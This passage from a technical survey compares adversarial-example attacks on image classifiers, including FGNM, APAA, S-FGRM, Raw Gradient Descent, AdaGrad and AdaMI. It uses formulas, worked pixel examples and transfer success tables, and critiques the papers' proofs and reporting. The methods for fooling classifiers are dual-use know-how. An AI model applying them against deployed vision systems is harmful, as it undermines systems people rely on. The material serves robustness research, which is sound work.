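Zou and colleagues tested their changes one at a time, starting from MI-FGSM with input diversity and translation smoothing. The attack ran for ten iterations with a perturbation budget of 16. They reported success rates only for defended models, but the experiment also shows how each change affected the size of the perturbation.

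| Version of the attack | Average success rate | Average change per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with the sign | 82.0% | 10.46 |
| With tanh | 82.4% | 9.14 |
| With Adam | 83.6% | 9.20 |
| With tanh and Adam | 83.1% | 7.86 |
| With tanh, Adam and narrower smoothing | 86.5% | 7.82 |
| With all of these and growing steps | 88.0% | 8.11 |

Tanh and Adam together made the average perturbation 25% smaller and raised the success rate by 1.1 points. This supports the claim that much of the perturbation in a sign attack contributes little. The evidence for better transfer is weaker, because most of the 6-point improvement came from the last two changes to the method. Narrower smoothing alone added 3.4 points. It doesn't depend on tanh, so it might also have improved a sign attack, but the experiment didn't test that.

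Zou and colleagues also measured the quality of images perturbed using Inception v3 with two standard metrics. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, which rises as the squared changes to the image get smaller, increased from 26.81 to 28.64 decibels, equivalent to the root-mean-square change falling from about 11.6 to 9.4. The structural similarity index, which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 for identical images, rose from 0.78 to 0.84. Both metrics only approximate what a person would notice.

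Lowering λ makes the perturbation smaller still. Zou and colleagues report that λ = 0.65 instead of 1.3 gives about the same success rate as the original sign attack, and that perturbation size can be reduced by up to 40% without loss of success. An attacker could also get a fainter perturbation by keeping the sign and lowering the budget. Comparing tanh with this lower-budget sign attack at equal average change would show whether tanh distributes the changes more effectively or only changes the image less.

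Results from the benchmark of Wang and colleagues suggest that the smaller perturbations may lower the success rate. On the same seven undefended targets, the tanh method succeeded on 31.5% of images on average. MI-FGSM, the closer comparison, averaged 34.3% and led on every target, by 0.1 to 5.0 points. A loss of 2.8 points would be modest if the tanh perturbations were again about a quarter smaller, but the benchmark matched only the budget and did not report the average change. The staircase averaged 25.0%, but this doesn't show that tanh is the better curve, because the tanh method accumulates gradients and the staircase ran without momentum.

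## Steps that follow the gradient itself

The staircase and tanh methods limit how much further one pixel can move than another in a single step. A step proportional to the gradient has no such limit, so a pixel whose gradient is 100 times another's moves 100 times as far. The attacker must also choose a multiplier for the gradient, and raw image gradients vary so much in size that no single value suits every image and every iteration. The fast gradient non-sign method computes the multiplier from the gradient itself. Another attack tunes it on separate images or trains a small network to predict it. A third compresses the differences between pixels until the choice of multiplier has little effect.

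### Matching the length of the sign step

Cheng and colleagues designed the fast gradient non-sign method (FGNM) around their argument that a gradient step gains more than a sign step of the same L2 length. The fixed version therefore stretches the gradient to exactly that length. At each iteration it computes

ζ = √n / ‖gₜ‖₂

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · ζ · gₜ)

where n is the number of pixels and √n is the L2 length of the sign vector. This ζ is the same as 1/r, where r is the root-mean-square size of the gradient's entries, so pixel i moves by α · gᵢ / r. A pixel whose gradient has size r moves by exactly α, one with twice that gradient moves by 2α, and one with a tenth of it moves by 0.1α.

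The method recomputes ζ at every iteration, so the step keeps its length even when the gradient grows fifty-fold during the attack. The attacker can still set α to the budget divided by the number of iterations. The extra computation is one sum over the pixels.

### How K trades length against direction

The adaptive version of FGNM drops the requirement that the two steps have equal length. It sets ζ to the K-th largest value of 1/|gᵢ| across all pixels, which is the inverse of the K-th smallest gradient magnitude. The pixel with that gradient magnitude moves by exactly α, pixels with smaller ones move less, and pixels with larger ones move more.

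Suppose an image has four pixels with gradients of 30, 20, 10 and 1 millionths, and the budget is 10α. The table shows the attack's first step in multiples of α.

| Step | Before clipping | After clipping | L2 length after clipping | Cosine with the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1, 1, 1, 1 | unchanged | 2.0 | 0.81 |
| FGNM, fixed | 1.60, 1.07, 0.53, 0.05 | unchanged | 2.0 | 1 |
| FGNM, K = 4 | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0.03 | unchanged | 1.2 | 1 |
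| FGNM, K = 3 | 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0.05 | unchanged | 1.9 | 1 |
| FGNM, K = 2 | 3, 2, 1, 0.1 | unchanged | 3.7 | 1 |
| FGNM, K = 1 | 30, 20, 10, 1 | 10, 10, 10, 1 | 17.3 | 0.93 |

A lower K gives a longer step. With K = 1, the fourth pixel's tiny gradient sets the scale, so the other three pixels' steps reach the limit. Clipping makes those three steps equal, although their gradients differ by a factor of three, and this turns the overall step away from the gradient.

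Cheng and colleagues explain the choice of K as a trade-off between the step's length and its cosine with the gradient, since the predicted gain depends on their product. But this doesn't explain why K = 1 would be a bad choice. In the example, the clipped step with K = 1 has a predicted gain nearly ten times that of the sign step and more than four times that of the step with K = 2. If the loss were linear, a longer step could never do worse, because each pixel contributes more the further it moves, up to its limit.

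Long steps are a problem because the gradient changes along the way. With K = 1 on a real image, nearly every pixel would jump to its limit at the first iteration, which is almost the same as FGSM. Whenever a pixel's gradient later changed sign, the pixel would jump most or all of the way to the opposite limit. The attack would rely on each gradient over the whole budget, although the gradient is often reliable only over a much shorter distance.

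Cheng and colleagues tried values of K across the whole range and chose 120,000 for undefended targets. Their images have 268,203 pixel values, so about 55% of them take a step longer than α. If the gradients had a Gaussian distribution, the first step would be about 1.7 times as long as the fixed version's.

### How well FGNM transfers

Cheng and colleagues made untargeted perturbations on Inception v3, using ten iterations and a budget of 16. Both versions of FGNM and I-FGSM fooled Inception v3 itself on every image. The table shows success rates on four other undefended networks.

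| Target | I-FGSM | FGNM, fixed | FGNM, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 29.4% | 41.9% | 48.7% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 20.3% | 33.4% | 44.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 18.9% | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| DenseNet-161 | 21.2% | 28.1% | 36.5% |

The fixed version gives the clearest evidence that the gradient's magnitudes help transfer. Its perturbations on Inception v3 were 8% shorter than I-FGSM's in L2 length, so their size can't explain the higher success rate. Clipping hardly affected them, and the steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the gradient, compared with 0.63 for I-FGSM. Across four surrogates, the perturbations were about 10% shorter. The paper gives this reduction as 2.1%, but 2.1 is the average difference in the paper's units of length.

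The adaptive version's further gain is harder to interpret because its perturbations were 89% longer than the fixed version's. I-FGSM left much of its budget unused, so a sign attack with steps of 2α or 3α would show how much of the gain comes from longer perturbations alone.

Cheng and colleagues report using K = 12,000 for those length measurements, but this is probably a misprint for 120,000. With Gaussian gradients and K = 12,000, more than half of the pixels would reach their limit at the first step, whereas they report that only 0.2% of pixel values exceeded the budget at the second iteration and 1.5% at the tenth.

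The FGNM paper's abstract reports an average gain of 9.5 percentage points on untargeted black-box attacks, while its introduction reports 11.3 points on ordinarily trained models. Both give the same maximum, 27.5 points, which comes from an attack that averages over scaled copies of the image. The two averages seem to cover different sets of attacks. In the detailed results, averaging both versions of FGNM over the five basic attacks and all 16 pairs of surrogate and target gives 11.3 points, and adding the four combined attacks lowers this to about 9.6. Both figures combine the two versions of FGNM, but on the basic attacks the adaptive version gained about 15 points and the fixed version about 7.

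FGNM also helped targeted attacks. Cheng and colleagues attacked each of four networks in turn, using the other three as surrogates, with 20 iterations, as in the staircase experiments. The table shows averages over the four target networks.

| Attack | With the sign | FGNM, fixed | FGNM, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 0.6% | 3.2% | 6.1% |
| Translation smoothing | 1.2% | 4.3% | 9.2% |
| Input diversity | 10.5% | 19.0% | 29.6% |
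| Input diversity and translation smoothing | 11.5% | 21.1% | 32.5% |

As with the staircase, some of the gain may come from finishing the attack sooner. With input diversity, the sign attack produced the chosen label on the combined surrogates for 92% of images, and the adaptive version did so for 99%. Finishing sooner can't explain the gain in the first row, where every method almost always succeeded on the surrogates.

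### Tuning the multiplier or learning it

*Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* appeared as a preprint in November 2021 and in a journal, IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence, in 2024. Its method, APAA, replaces α · sign(g) with γ · g, where γ is a single number called the scaling factor. Added to MI-FGSM, it gives

mₜ₊₁ = μ · mₜ + gₜ / ‖gₜ‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + γ · mₜ₊₁).

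Like ζ in FGNM, the L1 norm here removes the raw gradient's scale, and γ then multiplies the result. But the method doesn't rescale the running sum afterwards, so the steps become longer when successive gradients agree and shorter when they conflict. FGNM would rescale the sum to the same length in both cases.

In the simpler form of APAA, γ stays the same for every image and iteration. The researchers searched for the best value on 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images and on a separate set of 1,000 ImageNet images, then used it on the test images. The best value was 8 for CIFAR-10 and either 0.4 or 0.8 for ImageNet, depending on the attack. These values are of little use outside the researchers' code. If the formula is applied as written, dividing a 268,203-entry gradient by its L1 norm and multiplying by 0.4 would leave the image almost unchanged, so the ImageNet code must scale the gradient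 differently.

The other form uses a small neural network, called a generator, to choose γ. There is a separate generator for each iteration. It takes in the current image and its gradient and returns one number, so it changes the length of the step but not its direction. Training works as follows:

1. Pick two classifiers at random from those available.
2. Compute the gradient on one of them and let the generator choose γ.
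3. Take the step and measure the loss of the altered image on the other classifier.
4. Adjust the generator to increase that loss.

The second classifier is essential. When one classifier served both purposes, the generator learned to make γ as large as possible, which raised success on that classifier but sharply reduced transfer. This fits the explanation given above for FGNM's K, that very long steps succeed against the model that supplies the gradients but go beyond the distance over which other models respond similarly.

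### Smaller perturbations that transfer better

*Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* reports the average change per pixel alongside the success rate, which makes its comparisons more informative than most. The table shows perturbations made on Inception-ResNet-v2 with a budget of 16, ten iterations and a constant γ. The success rate is the average over eight undefended target networks. The third attack, enhanced momentum, averages gradients at points sampled along the previous gradient's direction.

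| Attack | Success, original | Success, with γ | Average change, original | Average change, with γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation smoothing | 79.4% | 81.8% | 10.3 | 8.9 |
| Variance tuning | 83.5% | 87.0% | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| Enhanced momentum | 91.2% | 93.4% | 10.5 | 9.4 |
| tanh method | 76.5% | 79.6% | 10.4 | 9.0 |

Success rose by 2.1 to 3.5 points in each case, while the average change fell by 5% to 14%. As with the fixed version of FGNM, larger perturbations can't explain the gains. The gains are smaller than FGNM's, but these attacks were much stronger to begin with and had less room to improve.

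On CIFAR-10, the largest gains came in targeted attacks. With a budget of 8 and RegNet as the surrogate, using γ raised the rate at which MI-FGSM produced the chosen label on seven other undefended networks from 42.1% to 49.8%. For the attack that averages over scaled copies of the image, the rate rose from 48.8% to 58.6%. The perturbations were again slightly smaller with γ.

One weakness in the comparison is that the scaled attack had an extra setting to tune. The paper reports a search for the best γ but lists no step size among the settings for the sign attacks. Tuning their step size α might close part of a gap of two or three points.

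The generator had little effect on the success rate compared with a constant γ. In one test, the researchers used two surrogates and scaled copies of the image to attack four other undefended CIFAR-10 networks. The average success rate was 95.3% with the sign, 96.7% with a constant γ and 96.9% with the generator. With four surrogates and three targets, the constant γ and the generator both averaged 97.7%, although the generator's perturbations were 6% smaller.

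The generator's factors averaged 8.4 in the first test and 7.7 in the second, close to the value of 8 found by searching. Their standard deviation was more than half the average in both tests, so the attack seems to work with a wide range of step lengths. The generator's main benefit is avoiding the search, but it requires two to three hours of training and a second surrogate.

The paper also offers a proof that steps along the gradient transfer better. The proof builds on an earlier finding that perturbations transfer better when their pixels interact less. Two pixels interact when changing both affects the prediction by more than the sum of their separate effects. The average interaction is expressed as Aγ² + 2Bγ³, where A and B depend on the loss and B is never negative. The paper then treats the sign step as a gradient step with a very large γ, and concludes that a smaller γ reduces interaction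 and so improves transfer.

Treating the sign as a large γ removes the difference in direction that the method is meant to correct, leaving only a comparison between a long step and a short one in the same direction. The formula also falls to zero as γ does, which would imply that an attack that barely changes the image transfers very well. The direct measurement on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images is better evidence, with clearly smaller interactions for APAA than for MI-FGSM.

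### Compressing the range of magnitudes

The sampling-based fast gradient rescaling method, or S-FGRM, multiplies each pixel's sign step by the logarithmic weight from Han and colleagues described in the previous section. The logarithm turns ratios into differences, so gradients of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 become −3, −2 and −1, equally spaced. Because the weight doesn't keep the ratios between gradients, the method is closer to the staircase than to FGNM. Most image gradients are extremely small, and the differences between them are tiny compared with the few large gradients. The logarithm spreads the small values out and pulls the largest ones closer to the rest, because doubling a gradient always adds 1. The upper limit on the weight, c = 2, compresses the range further.

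The table shows, in multiples of α, how far each method would move three pixels in its first step if the gradient's entries followed a Gaussian distribution.

| Pixel's gradient, relative to the root-mean-square | Sign | FGNM, fixed | FGNM, adaptive (K = 120,000) | S-FGRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 5.1 | 1.7 |

The largest gradient in the table is 30 times the smallest. FGNM keeps that ratio, and S-FGRM reduces it to about 4.5.

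The formula for this weight comes from the 2023 revision. Han and colleagues had printed a different one in 2022:

ln(1 + the value of −log₂|gᵢ|, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the image).

The experiments can't have used this formula. The minus sign reverses the order, so the pixel with the largest gradient would not change at all, while the one with the smallest would change most, by 0.69α. The formula also omits the gradient's sign, so no pixel value could decrease. The reported results are nevertheless close to those in the revision. With sampling and momentum, perturbations made on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 on 83.5% of images in the first version and 82.0% in the revision.

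### What sampling adds

Han and colleagues argue that rescaling makes the attack more sensitive to small errors in the gradient. An error affects a sign-based step only if it changes the direction in which a pixel moves, but it also affects the length of a rescaled step. Because the rescaling uses a logarithm, which depends on relative changes, an error of a given size matters most for the smallest gradients.

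Their remedy, depth-first sampling, averages the gradient over nearby points. It computes the gradient at the current image, adds random noise to every pixel and computes the gradient again. It then adds new noise to the noisy image instead of returning to the original. After adding noise 12 times, it averages all 13 gradients and passes the result to the momentum and rescaling steps.

The samples therefore drift away from the current image. Each move changes a pixel by up to 1.5 times the budget, or 24 levels for a budget of 16. Without clipping, the root-mean-square difference between the last sample and the current image is about 48 levels, three times the budget. In variance tuning, which uses the same noise range, every sample stays within 24 levels of the current image.

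Han and colleagues tested rescaling and sampling separately, without momentum. The table shows success rates for perturbations made with a budget of 16 and ten iterations. The last column gives the average over 12 pairs, each made up of a surrogate and an undefended target.

| Attack | Gradients per iteration | Inception v3 to Inception v4 | Average over 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 1 | 21.7% | 23.8% |
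| With rescaling only | 1 | 31.4% | 32.5% |
| With sampling only | 13 | 43.9% | 48.9% |
| With both | 13 | 60.3% | 63.0% |

On average, rescaling alone added 8.7 points and sampling alone added 25.1. Together they added 39.2, more than the sum of the two, which supports the idea that gradient magnitudes are more useful when the gradient is steadier. Most of the improvement over I-FGSM comes from sampling, which can also be used with the sign and needs 13 times as many gradients. The headline comparison, in which S-FGRM with momentum raises success on Inception v4 from 44.3% to 82.0%, includes both rescaling and sampling.

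Rescaling adds less to a stronger attack. An attack that combined momentum with three ways of altering the image averaged 83.4% over the same 12 pairs. Sampling raised the average to 89.0%, and rescaling then raised it to 90.9%.

The drift may account for much of the benefit of sampling. Han and colleagues replaced depth-first sampling with ordinary sampling, which averages 20 gradients at points scattered around the current image. With this change, the stronger attack's average was 83.4%, no better than without sampling. According to the 2022 version, the noise in that test had a standard deviation of 15, so its samples stayed much closer to the image than the later samples in depth-first sampling. The experiment doesn't show whether ordinary sampling over a wider range would have done as well.

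The success rates in this table and in FGNM's come from different experiments. Han and colleagues report 21.7% for plain I-FGSM from Inception v3 to Inception v4, while Cheng and colleagues report 29.4% with the same budget and number of iterations. This 7.7-point difference is nearly as large as the 9.7 points that rescaling added on this pair, so the final success rates can't be used to rank the methods.

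### Steps longer than α and the need to clip

All three methods let a pixel move by more than α in one step. Neither version of FGNM sets an upper bound on the step, and APAA multiplies the gradient by a factor instead of using α. S-FGRM limits the step to just under 2α when c is 2.

With α = ε/T, I-FGSM always stays within the budget, but these longer steps can exceed it. In a ten-step attack, a pixel that moved by 3α at every iteration would pass its limit at the fourth iteration and end at three times the budget. A pixel that moved by 5.1α each time would pass its limit at the second iteration. Under S-FGRM, a pixel could end at almost twice the budget.

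An attacker who replaces the sign in existing code therefore has to check that the code clips to the budget as well as to the valid range of pixel values. Otherwise the attack would appear stronger only because it exceeded the budget. *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* states that it clips at every iteration. The algorithm printed by Han and colleagues has no clipping step, but they discuss clipped pixels elsewhere, so their code presumably includes one.

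Clipping also turns the remaining steps away from the gradient direction these methods are meant to preserve, because it stops the pixels with the largest and steadiest gradients first, as in the earlier ten-step example. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may be why FGNM's fixed version gains almost nothing when combined with momentum.

Han and colleagues varied this effect directly by changing c. In the attack with momentum and altered images, raising c from 2 to 5 changed the success rate on undefended targets by a few points, usually upwards. For example, the rate rose from 86.2% to 87.2% when images made on Inception v3 were tested on Inception v4. The rate fell on adversarially trained targets. They attribute this to clipping but did not measure how many pixels reached the limit.

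## Carrying gradient magnitude from one iteration to the next

Suppose one pixel's gradient is +1 at the first iteration of an attack and −0.1 at each of the next three. I-FGSM raises the pixel once and lowers it three times, so it ends 2α below its starting value. But the four gradients add up to +0.7, and their running total is positive after every iteration.

The better direction for the pixel depends on why the gradient changed. If the four values are noisy estimates of the same slope, the pixel should go up, because the large first value outweighs the others. But if the pixel has passed a peak of the loss, the first value is out of date and the pixel should come back down. Carrying magnitudes forward therefore helps only if old gradients still describe the loss.

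MI-FGSM adds up past gradients but takes the sign of the total, so it would raise this pixel by a full α four times. Other attacks let the size of past gradients affect how much the pixel changes. Raw Gradient Descent does this by adding up the gradients without clipping the total. AdaGrad and AdaMI divide each step by a measure of the pixel's past gradients.

### Raw Gradient Descent

Yang and colleagues noticed that a raw-gradient attack loses much of its information to clipping. If a pixel's step would take it five times past its limit, clipping leaves the pixel exactly at the limit, and nothing records how strong the gradient was. Their method, Raw Gradient Descent or RGD, keeps a hidden copy of the perturbation, h, that it never clips. Starting from h₀ = 0, each iteration computes

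hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + γ · ∇x J(θ, x + clip(hₜ), y),

where γ is a multiplier and clip cuts every entry back to between −ε and ε. The attack clips a copy of h to compute each gradient and to produce the final image, but h itself can go past the limit.

The table shows three attacks on the pixel described above, each with a budget of 8. The sign attack uses steps of 2, and both raw-gradient attacks use a multiplier of 40. Except for the gradient and hidden-value columns, the columns show how far the pixel is from its starting value.

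| Iteration | Gradient | Sign steps | Raw steps, clipped each time | RGD, hidden value | RGD, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +2 | +8 | +40 | +8 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0 | +4 | +36 | +8 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −2 | 0 | +32 | +8 |
| 4 | −0.1 | −4 | −4 | +28 | +8 |

The raw attack ends at the same value as the sign attack because clipping cut its first step from 40 to 8. RGD's disadvantage is that it responds slowly when the best direction really has changed. If the gradient stayed at −0.1, the pixel would not start to decrease until the tenth iteration.

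The hidden value is always γ times the sum of all gradients so far. With a very large γ, nearly every pixel would be at its upper or lower limit, depending on the sign of that sum. RGD is therefore closely related to momentum with a decay factor of 1. Unlike MI-FGSM, however, it doesn't divide each gradient by its norm, so large later gradients can dominate the sum.

RGD updates each hidden value using the gradient with respect to the clipped image, a scheme known in optimisation as lazy projection. Yang and colleagues describe RGD as turning a constrained problem into an unconstrained one, and Guo and colleagues repeat this in their survey, but the description is slightly misleading. Once a hidden value has passed the limit, changing it a little has no effect on the image, so its exact gradient is zero and ordinary unconstrained optimisation would leave it there. The gradient RGD uses allows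 the hidden value to keep growing or to come back.

### Seven steps on CIFAR-10

Yang and colleagues included RGD in the seven-step test mentioned earlier, which compared sign and raw-gradient steps on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. They used a budget of 8 and tuned the step size separately for each attack. The last column gives the average change per pixel, summed over all seven steps, on the 0-to-255 scale.

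| Attack | Robust accuracy after 1 step | After 3 steps | After 7 steps | Pixels at the limit after 7 steps | Total movement per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 65.51% | 46.74% | 43.19% | 86.9% | 13.3 |
| Raw gradient, clipped each time | 58.74% | 46.70% | 44.54% | 59.1% | 11.7 |
| RGD | 55.65% | 45.14% | 42.88% | 70.6% | 9.3 |

The hidden perturbation more than makes up for the raw gradient's disadvantage, so RGD is slightly stronger than the sign attack. The final difference is 0.31 percentage points, or about 31 of the 10,000 test images. RGD used 30% less total movement and left fewer pixels at the limit, so bringing pixels to the limit isn't the only way to make a strong attack.

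RGD's ten-point lead over the sign attack after one step is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sign attack began from a random point, while the other two began from the original image, and the sign attack's step size was tuned for the final result. RGD and the clipped attack use the same formula for their first step, so the three-point gap between them after that step must come from different multipliers. RGD also brought more pixels to the limit in that step (34.5% against 24.2%), which suggests that its multiplier was larger.

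To explain the results, Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about a network with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss. The rise in loss in one step is at most

C · (size of the change) · (√loss before the step + √loss after it),

where C stands for terms that depend on the network's weights. They conclude that larger changes to the perturbation lead to larger gains. This doesn't follow, because the theorem limits the gain only from above. A step in exactly the wrong direction also satisfies the inequality.

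Their measurements don't support the conclusion either. In the seventh step, the clipped attack changed pixels by 1.2 on average and RGD by 0.4, but robust accuracy fell by 0.14 points under the clipped attack and 0.16 under RGD. Yang and colleagues also say that the sign attack makes larger changes than the clipped attack in later steps, but in their data it does so only in the first three steps.

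Yang and colleagues found that, with a budget of 16, RGD's advantage over the sign attack also shrank as the number of steps rose from 5 to 20. They recommend RGD mainly for short attacks.

### Transfer from ResNet-50

RGD gained much more in transfer attacks on undefended models. Yang and colleagues made perturbations on an ordinary ResNet-50, using ten steps and a budget of 8, and tested them on three other undefended networks. The table shows the success rates.

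| Dataset and target | Sign | Raw gradient, clipped each time | RGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 54.5% | 24.3% | 59.4% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 51.1% | 26.5% | 59.4% |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 29.0% | 22.4% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 65.7% | 43.1% | 79.7% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 58.2% | 45.9% | 72.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Inception v3 | 64.3% | 49.9% | 77.3% |

RGD's average lead over the sign attack was 6.3 points on ImageNet and 13.7 on CIFAR-10. With a budget of 16, the lead was about 7 points on both. The standard deviation over five runs was below half a point in every case, so random variation between runs does not explain these differences.

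Even on the surrogate, ResNet-50, the clipped attack fooled the model on only 79.0% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 98.8% for the sign attack and 98.2% for RGD. One likely reason is that the gradient grows during the attack, so a multiplier that suits the first steps can be far too large for the last. In the clipped attack, one oversized step can then move a pixel from one limit to the other. In RGD, the pixel changes sides only if the new gradient outweighs the sum of the earlier ones, so a large multiplier does less harm.

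The transfer test didn't include MI-FGSM, which is the main gap in this evidence. RGD differs from the plain sign attack in that it both accumulates gradients and keeps their magnitudes. Accumulating gradients alone, as MI-FGSM does, already improves transfer considerably. Comparing RGD with MI-FGSM at the same budget would show whether keeping the magnitudes improves transfer further.

### Dividing by past gradients

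RGD leaves gradients at their raw scale, so the attacker still has to search for a suitable multiplier. Another group of attacks avoids this by dividing each pixel's gradient by a measure of how large that pixel's gradients have been. Tao and colleagues point out that the sign is already a special case:

sign(g) = g / √(g²).

The sign divides the gradient by its own current size, which always gives 1 or −1. AdaGrad, an optimiser developed for machine learning, divides by the accumulated size instead. As an attack, it takes the step

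xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · gₜ / √(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₜ²)),

with the division done separately for each pixel. For the gradients +1, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, the first step is α and each of the others is about −0.10α. The pixel ends 0.70α above its starting value.

AdaGrad scales each pixel's step using only that pixel's own gradient history. A pixel with a constant gradient of 0.001 therefore takes the same steps as one with a constant gradient of 1: α, 0.71α, 0.58α and so on. The method doesn't restore the differences in gradient magnitude between pixels that the sign removes. In this respect it is closer to the tanh method than to the staircase.

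The reported benefit of AdaGrad varies greatly. In *Adapting Step-size*, Tao, Bao and colleagues (2023) found that it raised I-FGSM's average transfer success rate from 24.0% to 47.3% over 12 pairs of undefended surrogate and target models, with a budget of 16 and ten iterations. In the 2025 paper, which has several of the same authors, the same rule made little difference. With a budget of 8 and ResNet-34 as the surrogate, success rose from 20.6% to 21.4% on Inception v3 and from 13.5% to 14.4% on the transformer Swin-T.

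Step size probably explains most of this discrepancy. In 2023, I-FGSM used a step size of ε/10, while the researchers chose 1/16 for AdaGrad from a list of seven values. AdaGrad's first step therefore covered half the budget if pixels ran from −1 to 1, or nearly all of it if they ran from 0 to 1. In 2025, both attacks used ε/10. The earlier improvement may have come mainly from I-FGSM's steps being too short.

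### Attacks based on Adam

Adam combines momentum with this kind of division. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) turned Adam into an attack called AI-FGM in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer*. The attack divides each gradient by its L1 norm, then keeps, for each pixel, a running average m of the resulting gradients and a running average v of their squares. It then computes m / (√v + δ), where δ is again a tiny constant, and rescales the result to a chosen L2 length.

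Yin and colleagues had to remove the sign function for the division to have any effect. Dividing by √v changes the size of each entry but not its sign, so taking the sign afterwards would give the same direction as MI-FGSM.

AI-FGM's steps get shorter as the attack proceeds. With the published settings and a budget of 16, the root-mean-square change is about 3.1 in the first step and 1.0 in the tenth. Before clipping, the ten values add up to 16, the same total as for ten sign steps of 1.6. This makes the comparison with MI-FGSM fairer than it would be if AI-FGM took longer steps overall.

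Across 12 pairs of undefended surrogate and target models, AI-FGM succeeded on an average of 61.7% of images and MI-FGSM on 58.3%. AI-FGM did better on every pair, by 1.1 to 6.4 percentage points. However, the experiment changed the division, the step schedule and the use of the sign all at once, so their individual effects are unknown. The schedule alone is unlikely to explain the gain, because the tanh method, which also uses a form of Adam, improved when its steps grew instead of shrinking.

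Tao and colleagues also cite an attack based on AdaBelief, a variant of Adam that divides each step by how far the gradient departs from its running average. The attack therefore takes larger steps on pixels whose gradients are predictable.

### AdaMI

AdaMI, which Tao and colleagues published in December 2025, applies the idea behind AdaGrad to MI-FGSM. It divides the momentum by the past size of the momentum, whereas Adam divides it by the past size of the gradients. Each iteration computes

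mₜ₊₁ = μₜ · mₜ + gₜ / ‖gₜ‖₁

vₜ₊₁ = β · vₜ + (1 − β) · mₜ₊₁²

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + αₜ · mₜ₊₁ / √(vₜ₊₁ + δ)).

The first line is the same as in MI-FGSM, except that the decay factor μₜ falls slowly during the attack. In the second line, β sets how much weight past iterations have in v. If β is 0, v is the square of the current momentum, and the last line becomes a sign step. The step size αₜ is α/√t, so it shrinks with each iteration.

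The table shows the steps, in multiples of α, for the earlier pixel with gradients of +1, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. It uses μ = 1 and β = 0.5 and assumes that the L1 norm of the whole gradient stays constant.

| Attack | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| AdaGrad | +1 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.70 |
| MI-FGSM | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +4 |
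| AdaMI | +1.41 | +0.79 | +0.57 | +0.46 | +3.24 |

AdaMI differs most from MI-FGSM when a pixel's running sum is close to zero. If the sum drops from +10 to −0.1, MI-FGSM lowers the pixel's value by a full step, but AdaMI barely changes it.

Tao and colleagues also tested a version that divides by past gradients, as Adam does. Because the momentum adds up many gradients, it can be much larger than any one of them, so this version takes longer steps. It altered images more visibly than AdaMI did and, in the main comparison, transferred slightly less well. When the researchers added each kind of division to stronger attacks, dividing by past gradients transferred slightly better but again altered the images more visibly.

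### When sign descent fails to converge

Tao and colleagues' main theoretical argument for AdaMI is that it converges on convex problems, whereas sign-based attacks may not. They rely on counterexamples from *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues, 2019). The counterexamples are minimisation problems, so each method steps against the gradient.

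In the simplest one, the task is to minimise x/4 for x between −1 and 1, using a noisy gradient that is +4 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise. The average gradient is +1/4, so ordinary gradient descent tends to move towards the minimum at −1. Sign descent moves the right way one time in four and the wrong way the other three, always by the same distance, so on average it increases x. The pixel at the start of this section also has one large gradient and three small opposing ones.

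A plain attack on a fixed network has no such noise, because it computes the exact gradient. Another of their examples shows that sign descent can fail even then. The function is

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.5 · |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|,

which has its minimum of 0 at (0, 0). At (1.2, 0.8), the gradient is (1.5, −0.5) and its sign is (1, −1). A sign step lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by the same amount, so their sum stays at 2. If the step goes past the point where x₁ = x₂, the gradient becomes (−0.5, 1.5), and the next step goes back along the same line. On that line f is never below 1, so no choice of step sizes can bring sign descent to the minimum. Gradient descent lowers the sum at every step and can get there if its steps shrink.

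This second example depends on the sharp crease in the function where x₁ = x₂. Karimireddy and colleagues note that sign descent converges under more favourable conditions, such as a smooth function with Gaussian noise. They also give smooth functions on which it fails, but only when the gradients are randomly sampled. The crease example is still relevant to plain attacks because networks built from rectified linear units have many creases.

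To fix sign descent in training, Karimireddy and colleagues use error feedback, which also carries magnitude forward. It stores the difference between the intended gradient step and the sign step actually taken, then adds it to the next gradient step. They proved that, with this correction, sign descent eventually converges as fast as ordinary stochastic gradient descent. RGD similarly carries forward the part of the perturbation that clipping would remove.

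### What AdaMI's guarantee covers

Tao and colleagues assume that the loss is concave throughout the permitted region, which is the equivalent of convexity when maximising. They also assume that the gradient is bounded. If x* is the best possible image and x̄ is the average of all the images produced in T iterations, their theorem states that

J(x*) − J(x̄) ≤ O((‖m‖ summed over all pixels) / T),

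where ‖m‖ is the L2 length of the list of one pixel's running sums. Each length grows no faster than √T, so the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

The guarantee applies to the average of the images produced across iterations, but the attack returns the last one. The proof also requires the momentum to fade, so it multiplies the decay factor by λ at each iteration. The experiments set λ to 0.999, which lowers the factor by less than 1% over ten iterations. With μ = 1, the term that momentum adds to the printed bound would take about a trillion iterations to become as small as the leading term, so the theorem provides no useful bound for a ten-step attack.

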